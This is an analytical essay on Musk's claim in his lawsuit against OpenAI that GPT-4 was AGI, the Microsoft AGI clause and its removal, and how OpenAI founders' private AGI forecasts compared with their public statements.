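Musk's best evidence that GPT-4 was AGI came from Microsoft, which stood to lose if he won. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, medicine, law and other fields, often at close to human level. It concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out that even if most people did not accept GPT-4 as AGI, Musk's lawyers could reply that they were using Microsoft's definition.

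The paper deserves some weight. Microsoft researchers who had studied GPT-4 closely wrote it, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model if OpenAI's board had agreed with them. But Microsoft was also selling products built on GPT-4, and researchers have their own reasons to choose an exciting title. The paper also wasn't a statement of Microsoft's position on its contract with OpenAI.

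The larger difficulty is that the researchers qualified their claim. "Early" and "incomplete" both suggest that something was missing, and "could reasonably be viewed as" leaves room for reasonable disagreement. The AGI exclusion depended on whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Musk's lawyers quoted the cautious sentence and wrote in the next paragraph that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI", without explaining how an incomplete version could have done so. The lawyers themselves described one limitation of models like GPT-4, which produced an answer one piece at a time and couldn't go back to change course after a mistake.

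The central allegation reads, "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something that their client believes but cannot prove from direct knowledge. The phrase is common, and Musk's lawyers also put it at the head of the whole complaint, so it doesn't mean that they doubted this allegation more than the others. They had an excuse for not knowing directly how GPT-4 worked, since OpenAI had kept its design secret. But whether GPT-4 was AGI depended on what it could do, which anyone with a subscription could test. The lawyers could have commissioned a study of GPT-4 doing real jobs, but the complaint shows no sign of one.

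### The rumour about Q*

Musk's lawyers claimed that Q*, pronounced "Q star", had "an even stronger claim to AGI" than GPT-4. They based this on a Reuters report from November 2023 that several OpenAI employees had written a letter warning about the project's power. They admitted that it was "not clear what Q* is". They seem to have guessed from the name that it was related to A*, a standard method for finding a route through a maze despite dead ends. Such a method might let a language model abandon a bad line of reasoning and try another.

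They also suggested that the board had fired Altman that month partly because of OpenAI's "breakthrough in realizing AGI". The board said publicly that it fired him because he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, who was on the board, also criticised Altman's conduct when he testified in 2026, and is not known to have mentioned a breakthrough.

The rumour had some basis. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, and this kind of reasoning later contributed to AI's success in contests and proofs. So Musk's lawyers were right that OpenAI was working on something important, and their guess about its purpose was close. But few people called o1 AGI when it came out. The rumour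 also didn't support the claim about GPT-4, because a more capable successor would not show that GPT-4 was already AGI.

### Whether the board would ever have declared AGI

Even if GPT-4 was AGI, the exclusion had no effect until OpenAI's board said so. Musk's lawyers argued that it never would, comparing AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away. Three of the directors who had removed Altman left the board after he returned in November 2023, and the new members included Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist. The lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that Altman had chosen the new members himself with Microsoft's approval. Microsoft also gained an observer's seat. The lawyers called the new board "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and predicted that it would keep putting the decision off.

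They had identified a real flaw in the arrangement, which left a handful of directors to decide a question worth billions of dollars using a published definition that gave them no test to apply. TheWrap's column *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* made the related criticism that OpenAI had to seem close enough to AGI to justify keeping its research secret, but far enough away to keep earning money for Microsoft.

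However, the old board did not declare AGI either. GPT-4 came out eight months before Altman's firing, when the directors included Sutskever and two specialists in AI policy. Musk's lawyers praised that board for its expertise and its independence from investors. If GPT-4 was plainly AGI, those directors had eight months to announce it, and they showed by firing Altman that they were willing to upset Microsoft. Musk's best reply would be that they were preparing to announce it when they lost their seats, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

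The lawyers also described only one side of the incentives. A declaration of AGI would hurt Microsoft, but it might help OpenAI, which could then keep its best technology to itself or sell it to someone else. A board that cared only about OpenAI's profits might therefore have been tempted to declare AGI too early. This seems to have been Microsoft's worry, since the two companies later added a check on OpenAI declaring AGI but none on OpenAI failing to declare it.

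### OpenAI's reply and the reaction outside

OpenAI first responded to the claim in a memo to staff, which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent the day after Musk sued. Axios' *Memos* (2024) quotes Kwon as writing that GPT-4 could solve "small tasks in many jobs", but that the ratio of work done by people to work done by GPT-4 remained "staggeringly high". He added that an AGI would be a highly autonomous system able to find new solutions to longstanding problems, and that GPT-4 could not do this.

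The first argument is good but not conclusive. Kwon measured how much employers used GPT-4, and companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works. But GPT-4 cost far less than an employee, and thousands of businesses had spent a year trying to find uses for it. If it had outperformed people at most work, far more of those businesses would have given it that work.

His second argument set a higher standard than the Charter, which doesn't require AGI to solve longstanding problems. Very few people could pass that test. By the end of 2026, AI models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so AI could by then do what Kwon had said GPT-4 could not. It is less clear whether those systems were autonomous enough to meet the rest of his description.

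Kwon had reasons to deny that GPT-4 was AGI whatever he believed, since admitting it would have put Microsoft's licence at risk and given Musk an argument. But he was writing to people who worked with GPT-4 every day and would have noticed if his denial made no sense.

In court OpenAI said much less about AGI. Its lawyers said in March 2024 that Musk's claims rested on "convoluted—often incoherent—factual premises", Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (2024). They suspected that he was using the lawsuit to get OpenAI's technology for xAI. On 27 March they filed a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss a case because the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if all his facts were true. They called the Founding Agreement "make-believe", according to Local News Matters. They also filed a motion to remove some of the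 rulings that Musk wanted. Local News Matters linked this motion to his request for a judge to decide whether an unfinished product was AGI.

A demurrer let OpenAI attack the alleged contract without arguing about what GPT-4 could do, and neither side had to present evidence about AGI. This was sensible, because a court has to accept the plaintiff's facts at that stage anyway. OpenAI came closest to addressing the question in April 2025, when its formal answer to the federal lawsuit described GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI" (OpenAI, 2025), which presumably means it was not yet AGI. Even OpenAI's own lawyers did not keep to the Charter's definition of AGI. The filing describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. The Charter does not include the first part of that description, and the filing omits the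 Charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

Most outside commentators doubted Musk. The columnist in TheWrap called his claim that OpenAI had reached AGI "dubious". In Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*, Andrew Stoltmann, a securities lawyer who teaches at Northwestern University, said it would be "extraordinarily hard" to argue legally that the partnership with Microsoft broke OpenAI's supposed original commitment. He also noted that Musk had a history of suing people to send a message. If that was his purpose here, the allegation about GPT-4 succeeded without any ruling, because it led news reports around the world to discuss whether AGI had arrived.

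### Musk's own forecasts in 2024

Musk was still predicting AGI while his lawyers claimed that GPT-4 had already achieved it. In mid-March 2024, about two weeks after he sued, he posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. On 8 April, while the suit was still before the court in San Francisco, he spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He told Tangen that if AGI meant AI smarter than the smartest human, it would probably arrive in 2025, or at least within two years.

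These statements don't strictly contradict the lawsuit, because someone can believe that a machine with broad, roughly human abilities appeared in 2023 and that a machine smarter than everybody would follow in 2025. Musk also stated his definition in April, which most forecasters don't do. But he used "AGI" in public for the harder milestone while his lawyers used it for the easier one, and he had a legal reason to prefer the easier one in court.

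His behaviour in 2023 also suggests that he didn't regard GPT-4 as the threat he had feared since before OpenAI existed. About a week after its release, he signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training any system *more* powerful than GPT-4. If he had thought GPT-4 was already the greatest threat to humanity, he would more likely have asked OpenAI to switch it off. He is not known to have called GPT-4 AGI in the private messages that have become public.

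The allegation is therefore poor evidence of Musk's timeline, and his forecasts are better. He also stood to gain from the forecasts, since he was raising money for xAI that spring, but they fit with what he said before and afterwards. Both forecasts turned out too early, as people still did most jobs better than AI could at the end of 2025.

### The claim in federal court

Musk withdrew the state lawsuit before the judge could rule on OpenAI's demurrer. He revived the AGI claim that August as the last of 15 counts in the federal complaint, and legalpdf (2024) reproduced the count in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. His lawyers extended the claim to GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version from November 2023; GPT-4o, a May 2024 version that could also handle speech; and OpenAI's "next generation large language models". This was logical, because if GPT-4 was AGI, better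 models must be too. The count no longer mentioned Q*.

The claim had become less important to the case, however. Musk's lawyers now asked the court first to declare Microsoft's whole licence void. They wanted a ruling that the models were AGI, and therefore outside the licence, only if the licence was valid. A judge who agreed that it was void would not have needed to define AGI.

Musk's revised complaint of November 2024 increased the number of claims from 15 to 26, as Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) reports. Much of the new material was about competition law. It is unclear whether the request for a ruling on AGI survived this revision. If it did, it may have been among the claims the judge set aside for later.

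Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not consider the allegation that GPT-4 was AGI in her main ruling on the complaint, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (1 May 2025). The order covered the claims she had chosen to handle first, and none of them concerned whether a model was AGI. But she did weaken the legal argument behind the allegation. Both sides agreed that no single document contained the Founding Agreement, and she held that Musk's emails with the other founders from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to an express contract either. She let him continue arguing that the founders' conduct had created an implied contract. Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) described the result as a loss for Musk on most of his claims.

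Fortune (2026) reported that only two of the 26 claims were left for the jury by the eve of the trial. Neither depended on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk told the jury that AI as smart as any human was still to come, and he is not known to have testified that OpenAI had reached AGI in 2023.

### How the AGI exclusion ended

Musk's lawyers had relied on OpenAI's public description of the Microsoft deal because the contract was secret. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. Willison, who quotes the report, puts the total at about $100 billion.

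This would have been a serious problem for Musk if the case had gone further. Even if he had persuaded a judge that GPT-4 reasoned better than most people, Microsoft could have replied that the contract defined AGI by profit. OpenAI was losing money, and nobody suggested that GPT-4 could earn $100 billion. The test makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, since a brilliant machine might earn nothing if competitors gave away a similar one, and a fairly stupid product can be very profitable. Its advantage over the Charter's definition is that an accountant can check whether it has been met.

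GPT-4 does badly under nearly all of the definitions that people proposed during the dispute.

| What AGI has to be | Who used the definition | Did GPT-4 qualify in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent at a wide variety of tasks, like a human | Musk's lawyers, 2024 | Yes if breadth is enough, no if it has to match people |
| Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No |
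| Highly autonomous, and able to solve longstanding problems in new ways | Kwon, 2024 | No |
| Smarter than the smartest human | Musk, April 2024 | No |
| Able to earn investors about $100 billion | Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | No |

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Musk had wanted the court to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best systems, but under the new terms a declaration of AGI would no longer have done that. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had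 not changed.

Two months later they removed most of what was left. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal. The trial in Oakland opened the same day. If a judge had then agreed with Musk that GPT-4 was AGI, the ruling would probably not have changed what Microsoft could use from then on.

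## How the private statements compare with public ones

Sutskever and Brockman said publicly that AGI might come soon, but they gave a number of years only in private. Musk and Altman were, if anything, more specific about timing in public. Most of the public and private statements are compatible, and the clearest conflict is about safety.

| Subject | In private | In public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
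| Whether AI is coming | Altman, May 2015: almost certainly nobody can stop it | Altman, early 2015: very likely at some point | Agree |
| When, according to Altman | No date in 2015 | Early 2015: superhuman AI is probably decades away | Public version more precise |
| When, according to Musk | February 2016: DeepMind's chance likely passes 10% in two to three years | June 2017: AI beats people at everything around 2030 to 2040 | Compatible, public version clearer |
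| Openness | Sutskever, January 2016: share less as AI gets nearer | Brockman, March 2016: perhaps hold back dangerous technology | Agree, with different reasons |
| When, according to Sutskever | July 2017: 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | November 2018: near-term AGI is a serious possibility | Private version more precise |
| When, according to Brockman | January 2018: can happen within ten years | June 2018: nobody can confidently rule it out | Private version more precise |
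| Racing to build AGI | Brockman, January 2018: OpenAI should not join a reckless race | Charter, April 2018: OpenAI would stop competing and help a careful rival | Agree |
| Safety | Brockman, January 2018: on course to solve it in broad strokes in three years | Brockman, June 2018: nobody knows how hard it is | Conflict |

### Altman's blog and OpenAI's announcement

In early 2015, a few months before he suggested the laboratory to Musk, Altman wrote two blog posts about "superhuman machine intelligence". In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said it was hard to have strong opinions about whether it was "ten or one hundred years away", because nobody understood how human intelligence worked. He thought researchers might be completely on the wrong track or "one algorithm away".

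Altman was more definite in his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, where he wrote that superhuman machines were "probably still decades away". None of his known emails to Musk from 2015 includes an estimate, so his blog is better evidence of what he expected that year than the court exhibits are.

In a footnote, Altman suggested that readers make their own guess by assuming that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and that an average neuron fires five times a second, then working out when a computer could simulate that. Multiplying the two numbers gives 500 trillion signals a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, could do about 34,000 trillion operations a second, or 68 for each signal. If 68 were enough, the hardware already existed. Altman may have thought a simulation needed many more, or that finding the algorithms would take longer than building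 the computers. He named unsupervised learning as a weak point, and Sutskever listed it as an unsolved problem a year later.

There is some reason to think Altman meant what he wrote. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a forum post that reprints both essays, points out that Altman had no personal financial or reputational stake in AGI yet. He was also arguing for government regulation, and a shorter timeline would have made his case more urgent.

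OpenAI's first public statement was vaguer. In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". Brockman and Sutskever, its listed authors, explained that AI had often surprised people. Researchers had once expected a chess program to teach them how intelligence works, but the program that won mostly searched through huge numbers of moves. The news agency AFP included the line about timing in its report, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), so it reached a wide audience.

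This agrees with what Sutskever wrote to Musk ten weeks later, that the field still lacked key ideas. It fits less well with Musk's private description of AI that November as potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity. Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, had helped edit the announcement, but nothing in it suggests that the danger might be close. OpenAI also announced that funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. If OpenAI had expected a race to finish by 2019, it would probably have planned to spend faster.

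In their emails about the draft, the founders considered how it would sound. On 22 November Brockman told Musk that he didn't want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. He thought the text most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk wanted it to appeal more to the general public. He also asked for a much bigger figure than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and suggested $1 billion.

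Musk added that the commitment was real and that he would pay whatever others did not. But the nonprofit received only about $135 million in total donations. The founders chose the most prominent number in the announcement partly for its effect. They may have chosen its cautious words about timing for their effect too, since many of the researchers they hoped to hire distrusted predictions of human-level AI.

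The founders were least open about their rivals. Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group", and in the announcement OpenAI promised to "freely collaborate" with other institutions. The announcement did not mention Google or DeepMind, even though Altman had originally proposed the laboratory so that someone other than Google could build AI first.

### How open to be

Three weeks after the announcement, Musk received an email with a link to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a story about a cheap nuclear weapon that destroys half the world unless its maker builds it exactly right. The authorities are pleased that no country can monopolise the weapon and send instructions to every household. Within a week, both halves of the world are destroyed. The essay compares this to OpenAI's plan to spread AI as widely as possible.

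Altman had defended that plan earlier in December, in an interview quoted in the essay and reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*. He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor than that one AI would become a billion times more powerful than everything else. If there were only one such machine and it went wrong, he said, nothing could oppose it. The essay argues that this treats superhuman intelligence as a tool someone uses, "as if it were a microwave".

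In his private answer on 2 January 2016, Sutskever conceded more to the essay than Altman had in his interview. He understood it to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from modest ability to enormous power. If that can happen, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person who has enough hardware. He therefore wanted OpenAI to become less open as AI got nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

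OpenAI said something close to this to a journalist within three months. On 21 March, Brockman sent Musk two answers he had drafted for a fact checker at *Wired*. In one, he wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

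The two answers give the same policy but different reasons for it. Sutskever had told his colleagues that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, while Brockman's draft says only that it was likely to benefit the world. Sutskever's reason for secrecy was how close AI was, and Brockman's was how dangerous a particular technology might be. Readers of *Wired* could therefore have learned that OpenAI might stop publishing, but not that its research director would see this as a natural step when AGI was near.

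In its December announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders had therefore already planned exceptions to the promise, but the announcement didn't mention them.

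OpenAI announced the exceptions more formally in its April 2018 Charter, which said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in future. By Sutskever's private rule, this could have meant that OpenAI thought AGI was getting closer. It could equally have reflected worries about misuse of much weaker systems, which OpenAI cited in February 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2.

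### Musk's warnings

Musk was publicly warning about AI before OpenAI existed. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In a comment that appeared on the website Edge the next month, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared, so he may not have meant it as a public forecast.

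The Edge comment implies serious danger between 2019 and 2024. It sounds more alarming than anything he is known to have written privately about timing, including his February 2016 estimate of DeepMind's chances. But an AI could be seriously dangerous without being AGI.

Musk made his clearest forecast on Twitter in June 2017, a month before Sutskever's memo. Newspapers were reporting a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to beat people at everything by about 2060. Musk wrote, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo." He thought 2060 would be right only if progress were linear, and he believed it was exponential.

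Musk's tweet helps clarify what he meant when he estimated DeepMind's chances in February 2016. On one reading of that estimate, DeepMind had even odds of succeeding by about 2035, the middle of the range he gave on Twitter. He may have changed his mind in the 16 months between the two statements, but the tweet makes it less likely that he ever thought DeepMind would probably succeed by 2019.

Sutskever's memo, which reached Musk on 12 July 2017, gave much earlier dates than the tweet. Three days later, Musk told American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and urged them to regulate it before it was too late. He said he had access to the most advanced AI, but he did not mention that OpenAI's research director thought AGI might be possible by 2023. Perhaps he regarded the memo as confidential, or didn't believe it. In March 2018, six weeks after telling OpenAI's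 leaders that they were failing, he told a festival audience in Texas that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but again gave no date.

### Sutskever and Brockman on the near term

In a keynote on 9 November 2018, Sutskever said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reports that he based this on deep learning repeatedly breaking through supposedly insurmountable barriers. For example, the error rate on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. He also cited the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used to train AI systems.

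He had given Musk much the same argument 16 months earlier, but with dates. He is not reported to have explained in the talk what he meant by "near term", and he offered no guarantee. His listeners could have taken him to mean five years or twenty, but the statement was still bold for its time. Synced contrasted him with the many experts who thought AGI was a far-fetched fantasy, and with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argued that deep learning was only "one tool among many".

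Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince people AGI was possible within ten years. Five months later, on 25 June 2018, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), an interviewer asked him how far away human-level AI was and whether existing methods could achieve it. Brockman said that the question wasn't framed quite right, and that the field was "in a bit of a fog" and would stay there until things stopped changing so quickly.

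The next day Brockman testified before two subcommittees of Congress. According to the House transcript, he said that nobody knew whether more compute and better algorithms would soon be enough for AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out". Representative Daniel Lipinski asked him why he seemed to expect AGI sooner than the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Brockman answered that the growth of compute did not mean AGI would happen soon, only that it might.

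Brockman's testimony to Congress was bolder about hardware. He compared the recent growth in compute to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years. In five more years, he said, it would last 100 million years, a further increase of 125,000 times. Sutskever's memo to Musk had predicted that hardware would become 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in four or five years. Brockman's forecast was easier to meet because it covered the total compute used for the largest experiments, which can also grow by buying more chips. But his public forecast for the trend that mattered most to Sutskever's argument was at least as large as Sutskever's private one.

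He also gave the public much of the rest of the argument. In the interview he described OpenAI's Dota system, which played 180 years of games against itself every day, as an example of turning compute into data. This was Sutskever's case for self-play, without the claim that it might lead to AGI. In his written statement to the hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman titled one section "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". But he left out the memo's last step, that researchers would find the right algorithm within two to four years of getting the hardware, so his audience could not work out a date.

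Brockman also sounded less confident in public. In January he told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path" and that deep learning had a limited number of remaining weaknesses. In June he told VentureBeat that nobody knew whether the field's simple ideas were the right ones or would eventually break down. Both statements could be true, since a credible path can still fail, but they would have given a listener quite different expectations.

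The Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on 10 April, was also vague. In it, OpenAI wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". In a report dated 23 April, Zilis wrote that some staff had started to worry about AGI coming sooner. The two statements are compatible, since people can be uncertain about a date and still revise their best guess, but OpenAI gave no hint in the Charter that anyone there was doing so.

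The Charter does mention a number of years in one clause, where OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI could have written this while expecting AGI in 2060, so it isn't a forecast, but it does imply that OpenAI thought it might be able to recognise the last two years before AGI. The promise resembles what Brockman had privately told Musk in January, that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" attitude to a dangerous race, meaning that losing was better than causing a disaster.

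In March 2019 OpenAI launched its for-profit company and began seeking public interest in its fundraising plans. Brockman and Sutskever wrote *The OpenAI Mission* for the launch. They argued that recent progress had made AGI worth taking seriously, but admitted that its timing was hard to predict. Sutskever added that he had come to realise AGI might arrive on a timescale relevant to his lifetime. He was in his early thirties, so this could have meant forty years. If he still believed the dates he had given Musk, he was greatly understating how soon he expected AGI.

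### The conflict over safety

Brockman's statements about safety are harder to reconcile. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve the safety problem, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In his written testimony that June, he stated that "we do not yet know how hard it will be" to make AGI follow its operators' values. He wrote that some people thought it would be easy and others unimaginably difficult, "but no one knows for sure".

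Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is can hope to solve it in three years, but can hardly claim to be on course to do so. No known event in those five months would explain such a large change of mind. The two audiences wanted different things, though. Musk had complained that other institutions used safety research as a "fig leaf", and he was threatening to leave. Congress was deciding whether the subject deserved attention, and a witness who said his own laboratory would soon solve the problem would have given members a reason to do nothing.

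### What other researchers expected

The best evidence of whether the private forecasts were unusual among researchers is the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Musk was responding to on Twitter. Its combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The combined forecast gave AI a one in ten chance of passing a test stricter than most definitions of AGI by the end of the period in Sutskever's memo. An average respondent could therefore have agreed with Brockman that AGI "can" happen within ten years, and with the more cautious first half of Sutskever's forecast. Sutskever differed from ordinary opinion mainly when he wrote that researchers "will actually" find the algorithm within a few years of getting the hardware.

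Among the public statements, Altman's "decades" in 2015 was close to the typical view in the survey. Musk's range of 2030 to 2040 was 20 to 30 years earlier than the date by which respondents put the odds at 50%. Brockman told Congress that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected, which meant that OpenAI disagreed with most of the field, but he didn't say by how much.

But the survey is an imprecise benchmark. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 45 years when Grace's team asked about machines doing every task and 122 years when they asked about automating every occupation, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Only about a fifth of the researchers they contacted replied. At the hearing, the Government Accountability Office's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, told members that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come.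 He pointed out that scientists had not agreed on what intelligence was.

### Whether private means sincere

The private emails may not show what the founders really thought, because the founders also had reason to persuade Musk. In his memo, Sutskever asked Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, for thousands of GPUs and many more staff. In the text that OpenAI published, he called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control" and wrote that with enough of it, OpenAI would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A donor who thought AGI was forty years away would have had little reason to hurry. Brockman's ten-year figure appeared under the heading "Fundraising", in a list of what had worked on possible backers.

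In their September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted to Musk that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation" because they feared he would think less of them or leave. The admission concerned control of the company, not AGI timelines, but it shows that private messages to Musk from this period could be incomplete for tactical reasons.

The same memo gives good reason to think Sutskever was nevertheless sincere about the dates. It promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples by the end of August. Musk would know within seven weeks whether that had happened, and a failure would make Sutskever look unreliable. Someone exaggerating cynically would have been more careful with promises that were easy to check, and exaggerated only the distant ones. Sutskever was too optimistic about both, which suggests his optimism was sincere.

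Sutskever's dates were also much earlier than the 2030 to 2040 that Musk had given on Twitter five weeks before. If Sutskever had only wanted to please Musk, he could have agreed with that range. He may have wanted to frighten Musk into paying more, but an expert who gives a donor an implausibly early date also risks losing the donor's trust.

Public statements were distorted too, because the founders had reasons to be cautious. Brockman and Sutskever recalled that AI progress had stalled several times and that people had come to expect the field not to deliver. Another founder who named a year and missed it would have reinforced that view. Brockman had a further reason for caution when he testified to Congress in June 2018, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. A statement like "We can't confidently rule it out" is true whether the speaker thinks the chance is 5% or 80%.

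Recruitment encouraged bolder public statements. Young researchers were more likely to turn down Google's salaries for a laboratory that might soon change the world, and *The OpenAI Mission* ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Public statements could also be too cautious for another reason, so readers can't tell from tone alone which influence was stronger.

### Three ways to read the difference

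The founders may have expected AGI soon and hidden that belief. Sutskever had written down dates, but neither he nor Brockman is known to have published any. Brockman told Congress to rely on "forecasts rather than intuition", and when Lipinski asked how quickly AGI might come, he did not mention ten years. OpenAI also had a reason to stay silent, since a public forecast of AGI by 2025 might have attracted competitors or regulators.

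But the founders probably weren't trying to keep their beliefs secret, since they disclosed most of them. Brockman had shared the ten-year figure with several potential donors and investors, any of whom could have repeated it. He put his belief that AGI might come early into a heading in written testimony, and Sutskever announced a similar conclusion at a conference. Anyone following OpenAI closely in 2018 knew that its leaders took near-term AGI more seriously than most of the field did, so at most they hid how soon they expected it.

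A more plausible explanation is that they said much the same thing in public with fewer numbers. This fits the pairs of statements on timing and openness, and how people normally talk. A researcher will often give a colleague a rough guess that he wouldn't want to see in a newspaper, because the year would be printed without his conditions. Sutskever's forecast depended on hardware growth, a missing algorithm and the success of self-play, and would have lost most of its meaning in a headline. But this explanation doesn't fit Brockman's claim about safety well, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders sounded more confident as well as more precise when they wrote to Musk.

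The founders may also have told each audience what would persuade it. The best evidence for this is the safety claim, along with the billion dollars in the first announcement and Sutskever's remark that openness was useful for recruitment. The published record also fits, because Sutskever and Brockman mentioned a number of years only in messages about getting money. However, most of their surviving emails went to Musk, and most of those concern money in some way, so this pattern could easily result from which emails became public.

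Some of the founders' statements are hard to explain as attempts to tell people what they wanted to hear. In February 2016, when Musk was asking for urgency, Sutskever told him that AI was harder than Musk supposed. Altman weakened his own argument for regulation by writing that superhuman AI was probably decades away. And when OpenAI needed investors in 2019, its founders said publicly that they didn't know how far away AGI was, which was unlikely to attract them.

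The most likely explanation combines the last two. Sutskever and Brockman probably believed in private roughly what they said in public, that AGI might come surprisingly soon but nobody could be sure. They stressed the early end of what they thought possible when they needed Musk's support, and the uncertainty when they spoke to Congress or the press. Their private dates are therefore better evidence of how soon they thought AGI could arrive than of when they expected it.
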